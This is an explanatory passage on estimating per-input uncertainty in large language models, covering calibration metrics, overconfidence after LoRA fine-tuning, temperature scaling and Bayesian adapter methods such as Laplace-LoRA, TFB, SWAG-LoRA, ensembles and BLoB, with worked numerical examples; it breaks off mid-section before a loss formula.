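# Input-dependent uncertainty estimation for large language models

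## What uncertainty about a single input means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Uncertainty estimation assigns each of the model's answers a number that should track how likely the answer is to be wrong. The number has to change with the input to be of much use. A test set can show that a model gets 30% of its answers wrong, but a doctor, or a program that acts on the answers, needs to know which answers are likely to be in that 30% in order to check or discard them.

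Much of the research uses multiple-choice questions, since each has one correct answer and only a few possible ones.

### From logits to a confidence

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, shows a typical question from ARC, a collection of school science questions. It asks which landform is produced by the constructive force of a glacier. The options are (A) carved valleys, (B) piles of rock left behind by a melting glacier, (C) grooves in granite and (D) roughened hills. The answer is B, the only option in which the ice builds something up.

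The prompt stops where the letter should come. For each token in its vocabulary the model now computes a score, the logit. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, kept only the logits of the permitted answers, here A to D, and much later work uses the same set-up. The softmax function turns these four logits $z_A, \dots, z_D$ into probabilities that sum to one:

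$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}}$$

Suppose the logits are 1.0, 3.0, 0.5 and 0.0. The probabilities are then 0.11, 0.79, 0.06 and 0.04, and the model answers B with a confidence of 0.79. On a harder question, the logits might be 1.2, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The model answers B again, but with a confidence of only 0.35. So the largest probability is an uncertainty estimate that varies with the input and needs no extra computation.

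In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested the confidence of 14 chat models on five question sets. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but the better ones still tended to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 86% of the time. For the much weaker Falcon 7B, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. In the paper's toy example, a model has confidence 0.9 on every correct answer and 0.8 on every wrong one. Its probabilities are badly wrong, but a threshold of 0.85 catches every mistake.

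### Calibration error and log-likelihood

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of correct answers: of all the answers with confidence 0.8, 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into $K$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

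Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_k)$ is the share of correct answers in bin $k$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_k)$ the average confidence there. Samplawski and colleagues use 15 bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) needs no bins. It is the average penalty for giving the right answer $y_n$ to question $x_n$ a low probability:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

Take four predictions on questions with two options each.

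| Question | Confidence | Outcome | Probability of the right option | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.85 | wrong | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.65 | right | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.45 | 0.80 |

With one bin above 0.75 and one below, the upper bin has average confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.50, a gap of 0.40. The lower bin has average confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.50, a gap of 0.10. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.25. The NLL is the mean of the last column, 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) that a model would get by assigning both options 0.5 every time.

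NLL penalizes a confident mistake much more than ECE does. If the confidence in the wrong answer to question 2 rises from 0.85 to 0.999, the ECE rises only from 0.25 to 0.29, while the NLL jumps to 2.05. ECE also misses some failures, since random guessing with chance-level confidence gets a perfect score of zero.

### Why fine-tuning on little data causes overconfidence

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on examples of one task. Updating all the weights takes a great deal of memory, so practitioners often train an adapter instead, usually by the method LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

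$$h = (W_0 + BA)\,x$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer and $h$ is its output. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small, often 8. With $r = 8$, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Yang and colleagues give a total of roughly 6 million trainable numbers for LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters.

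Six million is still large compared with the training sets in this literature. Winogrande-small, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options, has 640 training examples. *C-LoRA* (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on 80% of them with a plain adapter. On the test questions, accuracy was 69.37%, the ECE was 29.76% and the NLL was 2.86. If confidence exceeded accuracy in every ECE bin, the model's average confidence was about 99%, even though it got about three in ten questions wrong. Its answers were more accurate than chance, but its NLL was about four times what it would have been if the model had given both options a probability of 0.5 on every question.

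The training objective explains a good part of this. Fine-tuning minimises the NLL on the training examples. Once the adapter gets all 512 of them right, the loss can still fall if the logits grow, because doubling every logit changes no answer and pushes each winning probability closer to 1. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that on a set with no errors, the NLL keeps falling as a single multiplier on all logits grows. Scaling up the logits can raise the loss only on wrong answers, and there are none until test time. More generally, Mattei and Loureiro call overfitting one possible reason for overconfidence, and cite results on logistic regression in which adding parameters does not consistently improve or worsen calibration.

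More fine-tuning data improves calibration. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on nested versions of Winogrande. The ECE of the plain adapter was 0.264 with 160 examples, 0.227 with 640, 0.170 with 2,558 and 0.053 with 10,234. Some of that drop may come from less repetition. At the benchmark's default of 5,000 steps with four examples each, training goes through the smallest set 125 times and the largest about twice. Fine-tuning on 640 examples raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0% but worsened the NLL from 1.656 to 2.614.

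Besides small datasets, instruction tuning and the length of training can also affect confidence estimates. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and ECE by 13.1%. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that the quality of confidence scores can change considerably after one more pass through the data.

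### One temperature for every input

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends as the simplest method and often the most effective. It divides all logits by one number $T$:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\ \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{held-out}}(T)$$

The fit uses labelled questions that were not in the training data. The model gets some of them wrong, so inflated logits increase the loss. If the held-out set were too small to contain a mistake, the theorem above implies that the fit would drive $T$ towards zero and make the overconfidence worse. With $T = 2$, the confidence drops from 0.79 to 0.53 on the glacier question and from 0.35 to 0.30 on the harder question. The largest logit stays the largest, so the answers and the accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that a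 higher temperature makes the probabilities more spread out for every input.

On Winogrande-small, Yang and colleagues used temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter $T$, to reduce the ECE of LLaMA2-7B from 30.8% to 12.8% and its NLL from 2.75 to 0.68. Accuracy stayed at 67.0%. A model with the same answers and a constant confidence of 67% would have an NLL of about 0.63, so the scaled confidences, which vary between questions, did slightly worse than a constant would have. A poorly fitted $T$ may explain part of the shortfall, since the held-out fifth of 640 examples is only 128 questions.

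Temperature scaling divides every input's logits by the same $T$, so it cannot adjust confidence for one input separately from the others. With two options, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so dividing by $T$ never changes which of two questions has the lower confidence. With four options the order can change, but only as a side effect of the shared rescaling. In practice, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, a global $T$ cannot correct errors that differ between domains or classes. If a model is overconfident on medical questions and well calibrated on history, a single $T$ has to compromise between them. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also points out that the fitted value transfers poorly because it is specific to the dataset used to fit it.

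### Averaging over many adapters

A plain adapter is a point estimate, one fitted set of weights. But 512 examples leave a great many settings of six million numbers about equally plausible, and those settings may agree on one question and disagree on the next. Bayesian methods keep a distribution over them. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the adapter weights $\theta$ before any data; Yang and colleagues use a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the fit to the training data $\mathcal{D}$ and gives the posterior:

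$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

To answer a new question $x$, model averaging weights the prediction of every possible adapter by its posterior probability. That integral has no workable exact solution, so in practice one draws $M$ sets of weights and averages their probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m), \qquad \theta_m \sim p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$$

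Rahmati et al. and Samplawski et al. both use ten samples, but three are enough to show the effect. If three sampled adapters give option A probabilities of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.90, the average is 0.90. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.45, the average is 0.50, even though the adapter that gave 0.95 would have chosen A with near certainty on its own.

The posterior is always an approximation at this scale. Restricting it to the adapter makes it computationally feasible, and Yang and colleagues argue that the Bayesian approach should also help most in fine-tuning, since pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated and fine-tuning data are scarce. Rahmati and colleagues object that existing Bayesian adapters neglect how the input affects uncertainty.

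### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

An averaged probability of 0.50 can have two different causes. One is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and would shrink with more training data. In one task from Samplawski and colleagues, the model must work out the output of a Boolean circuit from a diagram. Every circuit has one correct output, so any uncertainty comes from the model's lack of skill. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%.

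Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. In the sentence "Anna told Maria that _ had won", either name could fill the blank. A million more sentences like it would not show which name is right, but a preceding sentence about the competition might. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that aleatoric uncertainty, though considered irreducible, can be reduced by measuring more about each input.

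The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on how one sets up the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is treated as pure chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state, and the same uncertainty turns out to have been ignorance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and calls the use of these terms in machine learning incoherent. Researchers use each term for several distinct quantities, and the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is based on disagreement between weight samples, only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove and can be far off.

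Someone deciding whether to trust an answer, though, cares less about the cause of the uncertainty than about whether the model is uncertain on the right questions. The circuit a model cannot yet read and the sentence about Anna and Maria should both get low confidence, while the glacier question should keep its high confidence. Which methods can raise uncertainty on one input while leaving it low on another, and how can we check that they have?

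## Adding a weight distribution to a finished adapter

Some methods turn a trained adapter into a distribution over weights without fine-tuning it again. They use the trained weights as the mean and differ in how they set the spread around it. Laplace-LoRA (Yang et al.) derives the spread from the curvature of the training loss. Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) adds as much random noise as it can without noticeably changing the adapter's performance. SWAG-LoRA measures how much the weights moved late in training, so it requires copies of the weights saved during that period.

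### Laplace-LoRA: spread from curvature

Near a well-fitted weight, the training loss looks like the bottom of a bowl. In a steep bowl a small change ruins the fit, so the data have pinned the weight down. In a shallow bowl many values fit about equally well. The Laplace approximation turns this steepness into a variance by replacing the posterior with a Gaussian around the trained weights $\hat\theta$:

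$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $F$ is the curvature from the training data and $\lambda$ is the prior precision, which is one divided by the prior variance. For a single weight with $F = 96$ and $\lambda = 4$, the variance is 1/100 and the standard deviation is 0.1. If the data don't constrain the weight, $F$ is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5, the same as under the prior. A Gaussian has only one peak, so the approximation ignores any equally good weight settings far from $\hat\theta$.

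The exact curvature can be negative in some directions, which would give meaningless negative variances. Yang and colleagues therefore use the Fisher information, which *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives in this form:

$$F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x_n, \hat\theta)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x_n, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x_n, \theta)^{\top}\right]$$

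The expectation is over the model's predicted distribution of answers, so the true labels affect the curvature only through $\hat\theta$. A question with two options contributes curvature proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's confidence. This factor is 0.09 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.001 at 0.999. If the model's confidence is close to 1 on every training question, the curvature is therefore small, and the prior determines most of the spread of the adapter's weight distribution.

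With six million adapter weights, $F$ would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues compute a separate block for each thin matrix, which discards all correlations between layers and also those between the $A$ and $B$ of one adapter. Even so, an $A$ of size 8 by 4,096 has 32,768 weights, and its block has over a billion entries. The Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC) replaces the block with two smaller matrices:

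$$F_A \approx S_{\text{in}} \otimes S_{\text{grad}}$$

$S_{\text{in}}$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that describes how the inputs to $A$ vary together over the training data. $S_{\text{grad}}$ is 8 by 8 and does the same for the gradients at $A$'s output. The Kronecker product, written $\otimes$, multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. This approximation ignores any connection between a layer's inputs and the gradients that come back to it.

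The larger factor still has as many entries as the frozen weight matrix, so building it would defeat the purpose of using a small adapter. Yang and colleagues instead process the training vectors one at a time and keep only the ten strongest components, or 40,960 numbers. Dropping the others amounts to assuming that the training data carry no information about those directions. With an adapter rank of 8 and ten components, at most 80 of the 32,768 directions in $A$ have less variance than under the prior, and the rest keep the full prior variance.

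A version that needs less computation keeps only the diagonal of the curvature and so treats every weight as independent. Compared with the plain adapter on LLaMA2-7B, it was much less accurate on the ARC questions and had a higher ECE on three of six datasets.

### From weights to sampled logits

One could now sample adapters and run the model with each. Earlier work on Laplace approximations commonly found that a linear approximation of the network predicts better, so Yang and colleagues use one:

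$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J_x(\theta - \hat\theta), \qquad f_\theta(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(f_{\hat\theta}(x),\ J_x \Sigma J_x^{\top}\bigr)$$

The vector $f_\theta(x)$ contains the logits of the permitted answers, and the matrix $J_x$ contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each adapter weight. Because the approximation makes the logits linear in the weights, a Gaussian over the weights gives a Gaussian over the logits. The approximation ignores any curvature in the network's response further from $\hat\theta$.

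The variance of the logits depends on the question, even though the weight distribution is the same for every question. For example, the trained adapter might have a logit gap of 3, and so a confidence of 0.95, on each of two questions with two options. If only the unconstrained weight from above is uncertain, its standard deviation of 0.5 affects the two questions differently. On the first question, the gap changes by 1 per unit of this weight, so the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5. Draws at one standard deviation below the mean, at the mean and one above it give gaps of 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and the average confidence stays at 0.95. On the second question, the gap changes by 6 per unit, so it has a standard deviation of 3. The same draws give gaps of 0, 3 and 6, with confidences of 0.50, 0.95 and 1.00, and the average falls to 0.82.

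With more than two options, the logits have to be sampled jointly. Yang and colleagues also tried two closed-form shortcuts and sampling each logit independently, all of which ignore how the logits vary together. Joint sampling had the highest accuracy throughout and was among the best on NLL.

Computing the slopes adds memory and computation to prediction. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Laplace-LoRA has to backpropagate through the model at test time, unlike ordinary prediction. Backpropagation needs the layers' intermediate results, and $J_x$ needs one slope for each combination of answer and adapter weight, or about 24 million numbers for a four-option question on LLaMA2-7B. The intermediate results, the slopes and the curvature factors all grow as a model gets wider and deeper. This is probably why Yang and colleagues found little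 memory overhead when fitting the distribution, while Samplawski and colleagues found that memory use during prediction scaled poorly with model size.

### The prior precision and underconfidence

Because so many directions keep the prior variance, the choice of $\lambda$ matters a lot. If $\lambda$ falls from 4 to 0.04 in the single-weight example, the standard deviation of the weight with $F = 96$ rises only from 0.100 to 0.102, while that of the unconstrained weight rises from 0.5 to 5.

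Yang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ in two ways. If they have a validation set, they adjust $\lambda$ by gradient descent until the sampled logits give the lowest NLL on it. Otherwise they maximise the marginal likelihood, an estimate of how probable the training answers are under a given prior. With $D$ adapter weights, its logarithm is approximately

$$\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \lambda) \approx \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{D}{2}\log\lambda - \frac{1}{2}\log\det(F + \lambda I)$$

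This needs no validation data, but it assumes that $\hat\theta$ is the peak of the posterior under the prior in question. Yang and colleagues broke that assumption by fine-tuning with a weight decay of zero, which amounts to using no prior. For a weight with $F = 0$, the last two terms of the formula cancel and leave only $-\lambda\hat\theta^2/2$, which is largest at the smallest possible $\lambda$. Training under a prior would have pulled such a weight to zero, where it would not affect $\lambda$. Without a prior, the weight keeps whatever value it had, and thousands of weights like it can lower $\lambda$.

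*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) reports this failure in practice. For adapters trained without a prior, choosing the prior precision by marginal likelihood gave values orders of magnitude below the paper's own estimate, which is available before fine-tuning, and made the predictions underconfident. Fine-tuning under the estimated prior sharply reduced the ECE of both the plain adapter and the Laplace version, and made the precision chosen afterwards matter much less. Training with the prior lowered accuracy on the smallest training sets but had little effect on it with about a thousand examples or more. It also means training the adapter again, which loses the main convenience of starting from a finished one.

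Yang and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA can improve or worsen calibration. With $\lambda$ chosen using the marginal likelihood, it cut the ECE of LLaMA2-7B on Winogrande-small from 31.2% to 2.1%, but raised the ECE of Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy from 8.5% to 21.6%. Mistral's accuracy was 89.4%, so overconfidence alone can't explain the higher ECE, because average confidence would have to be 111%. The NLL improved from 0.75 to 0.48 because flatter probabilities reduce the penalty for confident mistakes, so the NLL alone would not have revealed the problem. The higher ECE also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points.

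Restricting the distribution to the output layer takes less computation, but Yang and colleagues found that almost all of the full method's logit variance came from the lower layers. When $\lambda$ was set using the marginal likelihood, the output-layer version therefore had too little variance and stayed overconfident on several datasets. Tuning $\lambda$ on validation data fixed much of this by widening the distribution until the logits varied enough. This can be sensible, but the width is then chosen for performance on the validation data, and Yang and colleagues note that it differs dramatically from the width Bayesian inference would give for that layer.

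### TFB: as much noise as the adapter can take

In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) leave $B$ fixed and add Gaussian noise to $A$. A single number, $\sigma_q$, controls all of the noise. The method uses neither curvature nor gradients.

Giving every entry of $A$ the same noise would have an arbitrary effect. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the adapter $BA$ unchanged, but it doubles the effect of any noise in $A$. Shi and colleagues remove this ambiguity with a singular value decomposition, which splits $B$ into a set of perpendicular directions $U$, their strengths $d_1, \dots, d_r$ and a rotation $V$:

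$$B = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^{\top}, \qquad B' = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d), \qquad A' = V^{\top}A$$

The new pair has the same product as the old one. Each entry in row $i$ of $A'$ then gets noise with standard deviation $\sigma_q/d_i$. For example, if the rank is 2, the strengths are 2 and 0.5, and $\sigma_q$ is 0.01, the noise in the two rows has standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.02, and multiplying by $B'$ scales both to 0.01. The full weight matrix receives equal noise in each of the $r$ directions that the adapter can reach and none in any other.

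In tests with one set of trained weights, this design had a slightly better average rank on ECE than constant noise in $A$, but constant noise did slightly better on NLL. The stronger argument for the decomposition is that equivalent adapters always get the same distribution.

To find $\sigma_q$, Shi and colleagues use an anchor set, a sample of questions on which they check the adapter with and without noise. They look for the largest $\sigma_q$ that changes a performance measure $l$ by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

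$$\max\ \sigma_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\,l(\sigma_q) - l(0)\,| \le \epsilon$$

In the main experiments, the anchor set is 500 training questions, and the measure is the NLL with the adapter's own answers as labels. The tolerance is 0.3% of the starting value. A binary search tries the midpoint of a range, then keeps the half that must contain the point where the NLL reaches its limit. In the example below, the range of 0.001 to 0.015 and the five steps are the paper's settings, but the NLL values are invented. The adapter starts with an NLL of 0.4000, so the limit is 0.4012.

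| Step | Range | Midpoint tried | NLL with noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 to 0.0150 | 0.0080 | 0.4030 | too much, keep the lower half |
| 2 | 0.0010 to 0.0080 | 0.0045 | 0.4009 | acceptable, keep the upper half |
| 3 | 0.0045 to 0.0080 | 0.0063 | 0.4018 | too much, keep the lower half |
| 4 | 0.0045 to 0.0063 | 0.0054 | 0.4013 | too much, keep the lower half |
| 5 | 0.0045 to 0.0054 | 0.0049 | 0.4011 | acceptable |

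The search ends with $\sigma_q = 0.0049$, and every layer of the adapter gets this scale. At test time, TFB averages over ten sampled adapters.

### What the theorem guarantees

Shi and colleagues prove a link between this search and variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by trading its fit to the data against its distance from the prior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that distance. For any weight $\kappa > 0$ on the distance, there is some limit $\tilde\epsilon$ for which these two problems have the same solution:

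$$\min_{\sigma_q}\ l(\sigma_q) + \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\sigma_q} \,\|\, p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max\ \sigma_q \ \text{ subject to } \ l(\sigma_q) \le \tilde\epsilon$$

The measure $l$ must be the NLL and must be convex for noise scales between zero and some bound. The prior must be a Gaussian around the trained weights with a standard deviation above that bound. Under these conditions, the KL divergence shrinks as $\sigma_q$ grows towards the prior's width, so the largest $\sigma_q$ within the limit also gives the permitted distribution closest to the prior. Setting $\kappa$ to one divided by the number of examples gives ordinary variational inference.

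The guarantee establishes that a suitable limit exists, but it doesn't identify 0.3% as that limit for any particular prior. It also requires a prior whose mean is the trained adapter, which nobody could have specified before seeing the data. Laplace-LoRA's prior, by contrast, has a mean of zero.

### How the tolerance and anchor set affect TFB

When the adapter's own answers are used as labels, the search has no information about which answers are wrong. It measures how much noise the adapter's behaviour can withstand, so the tolerance determines how uncertain the result is. In the invented example, the NLL rises roughly with the square of the noise, so a tolerance of 1% would nearly double the allowed scale, to about 0.0093. Setting the tolerance takes some judgement from the user, because Shi and colleagues recommend a larger one for overfitted adapters. On LLaMA2-7B, they chose between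 0.5% and 1% according to how overfitted the adapter was.

If the tolerance is too small, some overconfidence remains. On Winogrande-small, the plain adapter of Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 17.0%, and TFB with the usual 0.3% rule only reduced it to 13.0%. When Shi and colleagues allowed 1% of the answers on the anchor set to change, the ECE fell to 8.8%. Using labelled held-out questions for the search creates a different problem. Noise often improves an overconfident adapter's NLL on such questions, and because the rule limits change in either direction, it would reject noise that improves the NLL by more than the tolerance.

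The number of anchor questions seems to matter little, since sizes from 100 to 2,000 made no clear difference on ARC-Easy. Their source can matter more. Shi and colleagues replaced the training questions with unlabelled test questions and called the effect negligible. That description is fair for the plain adapter on familiar data, where the ECE changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The effect was much larger when they tested an adapter fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, on college chemistry. The ECE was 14.6% with anchors from the training data and 29.7% with anchors from the test data, close to the 32.5% of the adapter without noise.

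TFB also spreads its noise evenly over the adapter's directions in every layer, regardless of how tightly the training data constrain each direction. Laplace-LoRA, by contrast, narrows the distribution where the data constrain the weights. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that TFB's simple distribution may miss more complex patterns of uncertainty.

### SWAG-LoRA: spread from late training

Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, take the spread from the path of training itself. They hold the learning rate constant, at half the maximum used for fine-tuning, so that the weights keep moving around a good solution instead of settling. They generally record the adapter weights once per pass through the data, and use the average $\bar{w}$ as the mean of a Gaussian:

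$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}\bigl(\bar{w},\ \tfrac{1}{2}(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}})\bigr)$$

The diagonal part is the variance of each weight over the recorded copies. A weight with values of 0.26, 0.30 and 0.34 has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. The low-rank part uses the last few copies to capture which weights moved together. Onal and colleagues average the predictions of 15 sampled adapters.

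Averaging the weights without sampling made LLaMA2-7B more accurate but less well calibrated. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 81.2%, while the NLL worsened from 0.68 to 1.00 and the ECE from 9.1% to 14.9%. Sampling around the same average brought the NLL to 0.60 and the ECE to 4.8%, with accuracy at 81.9%, so the improvement in calibration came from the spread of the weights. A scale factor on the samples lets the user trade some accuracy for better calibration, much as the tolerance does in TFB. A higher learning rate moves the weights further apart, and the spread then reflects the optimiser as much as the data.

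On all four test sets with distribution shift, SWAG-LoRA from a single training run was more accurate than the plain adapter but less well calibrated. On computer science questions, for instance, its ECE was 20.7%, against 11.4% for the plain adapter. Combining five separately trained SWAG adapters lowered the ECE below the plain adapter's on every set except computer science, but this requires five rounds of fine-tuning.

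## Learning a weight distribution during fine-tuning

A distribution added to a finished adapter is centred on the weights that ordinary fine-tuning found, even if those weights are overfitted. Other methods keep some or all of the adapter random during training, so the randomness also affects the distribution's centre. The random part can be the whole adapter, a mask, every entry of a matrix, or a single number for each rank.

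### Ensembles of adapters

The simplest method is to fine-tune several adapters with different random seeds and average their predictions. The seed determines the starting values of $A$ and the order of the training examples, so the adapters end up with different weights. Each adapter acts as a sample from the weight distribution, although training does not ensure that the samples follow the posterior.

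In *BLoB*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three adapters for LLaMA2-7B on Winogrande-small. The ensemble had an ECE of 28.5%, hardly better than the 29.8% of a single adapter. This may be partly because of how they combined the predictions. Suppose three adapters have logit gaps of 10, 10 and −4 between two options. Averaging their probabilities gives a confidence of 0.67, but averaging their logits gives 0.995, which hides the disagreement. Wang and colleagues report averaging logits, but they also call the softmax outputs "logits", so they may have averaged probabilities.

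The ensemble helped more on unfamiliar questions. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, a single adapter had an ECE of 22.2% on ARC-Challenge, the harder of the two ARC sets, compared with 7.6% for the ensemble.

### Rényi ensembles: sharing out the training examples

In an ordinary ensemble, every adapter tries to fit every training example. Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, train $M$ adapters jointly and let them specialise. If adapter $i$ gives the correct answer a probability of $p_i$, the loss on that example is

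$$\ell_\alpha = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^{\alpha}\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

$\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The loss is the average of the adapters' separate NLLs when $\alpha$ is close to 0, as in ordinary variational inference, and the NLL of their averaged prediction when $\alpha$ is 1. The responsibility $w_i$ is the share of the example's training signal that goes to adapter $i$. If two adapters assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct answer, their shares are equal when $\alpha$ is close to 0, 0.75 and 0.25 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 0.9 and 0.1 when $\alpha$ is 1.

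A numerical example from the paper shows why this leads to specialists. A generalist gives the correct answers to two questions a probability of 0.3 each. One specialist gives 0.9 on the first question and 0.01 on the second, and another does the reverse. When $\alpha$ is near 0, each adapter is scored by the product of its probabilities, which is 0.09 for the generalist and 0.009 for either specialist. When $\alpha = 1$, the adapters are scored by their average prediction, which is 0.455 on each question for the two specialists together and 0.3 for the generalist. The specialists start to score higher than the generalist at an $\alpha$ of about 0.56.

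For long answers, $\alpha = 1$ can split the training signal too unevenly among the adapters. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences per token can send nearly all of the signal to one adapter. An $\alpha$ below 1 makes the split more even.

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues trained eight adapters on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. The adapters performed similarly with $\alpha = 0$ and specialised with $\alpha = 0.8$, mainly on questions that the pretrained model had answered incorrectly. They also trained ten adapters on human preferences and tested which requests each one refused. For Phi-3-mini, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.8 increased the variance of refusals between adapters from 0.054 to 0.118 on harmless requests that look harmful, but left it at about 0.05 on harmful ones. The adapters disagreed more where the right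 behaviour is harder to judge, but that alone doesn't make their probabilities calibrated.

The adapters can still collapse into near copies of one another. A penalty that pushes them apart would prevent this, but one of its settings is hard to tune for so many weights. The MMLU experiments used a simpler penalty, similar to weight decay, so diversity depends mostly on how the adapters are initialized. The loss also does little to distinguish the adapters on a small, clean training set. If every adapter gives every correct answer a probability close to 1, the loss is near zero for any $\alpha$ and the responsibilities are equal. At test time the correct answer is unknown, so all adapters get equal weight on every question.

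### Dropout at test time

Dropout sets a random subset of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. In an adapter, it usually acts on the input to $A$, which is equivalent to zeroing random columns of $A$. Practitioners normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the model several times with different values dropped, and averages the predicted probabilities.

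This needs only one adapter and no new trainable parameters. But the user fixes the dropout rate in advance, and training cannot raise it where the data leave the weights uncertain. Training also teaches the adapter to give the same answers across the dropout masks later used to estimate uncertainty. With a 10% dropout rate and ten averaged runs, Wang and colleagues reduced the ECE on Winogrande-small only from 29.8% to 28.0%.

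### BLoB: a mean and a spread for every entry of A

BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) learns the amount of noise. It gives each entry of $A$ its own Gaussian, with a mean $\mu_{ij}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{ij}$. To sample a weight matrix, it draws a matrix $E$ of standard Gaussian noise and computes

$$W = W_0 + B\,(A_\mu + A_\sigma \odot E)$$

where $A_\mu$ and $A_\sigma$ contain the means and standard deviations and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Writing the sample this way, known as the reparameterisation trick, leaves all the randomness in $E$. Backpropagation can then compute how the loss depends on the means and the standard deviations.

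$B$ has no distribution. It starts at zero, so the noise in $A$ has no effect on the output at first, and the model begins identical to the pretrained one. If $B$ were random too, the product of two noisy matrices would disturb the output from the first step. Wang and colleagues tried this, and training failed on every dataset. Training worked once they greatly reduced the initial noise in $B$, but the ECE on ARC-Easy was then 5.9%, compared with 3.6% when $B$ had no distribution.

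BLoB minimises the following loss, which is the negative ELBO when $\beta = 1$:

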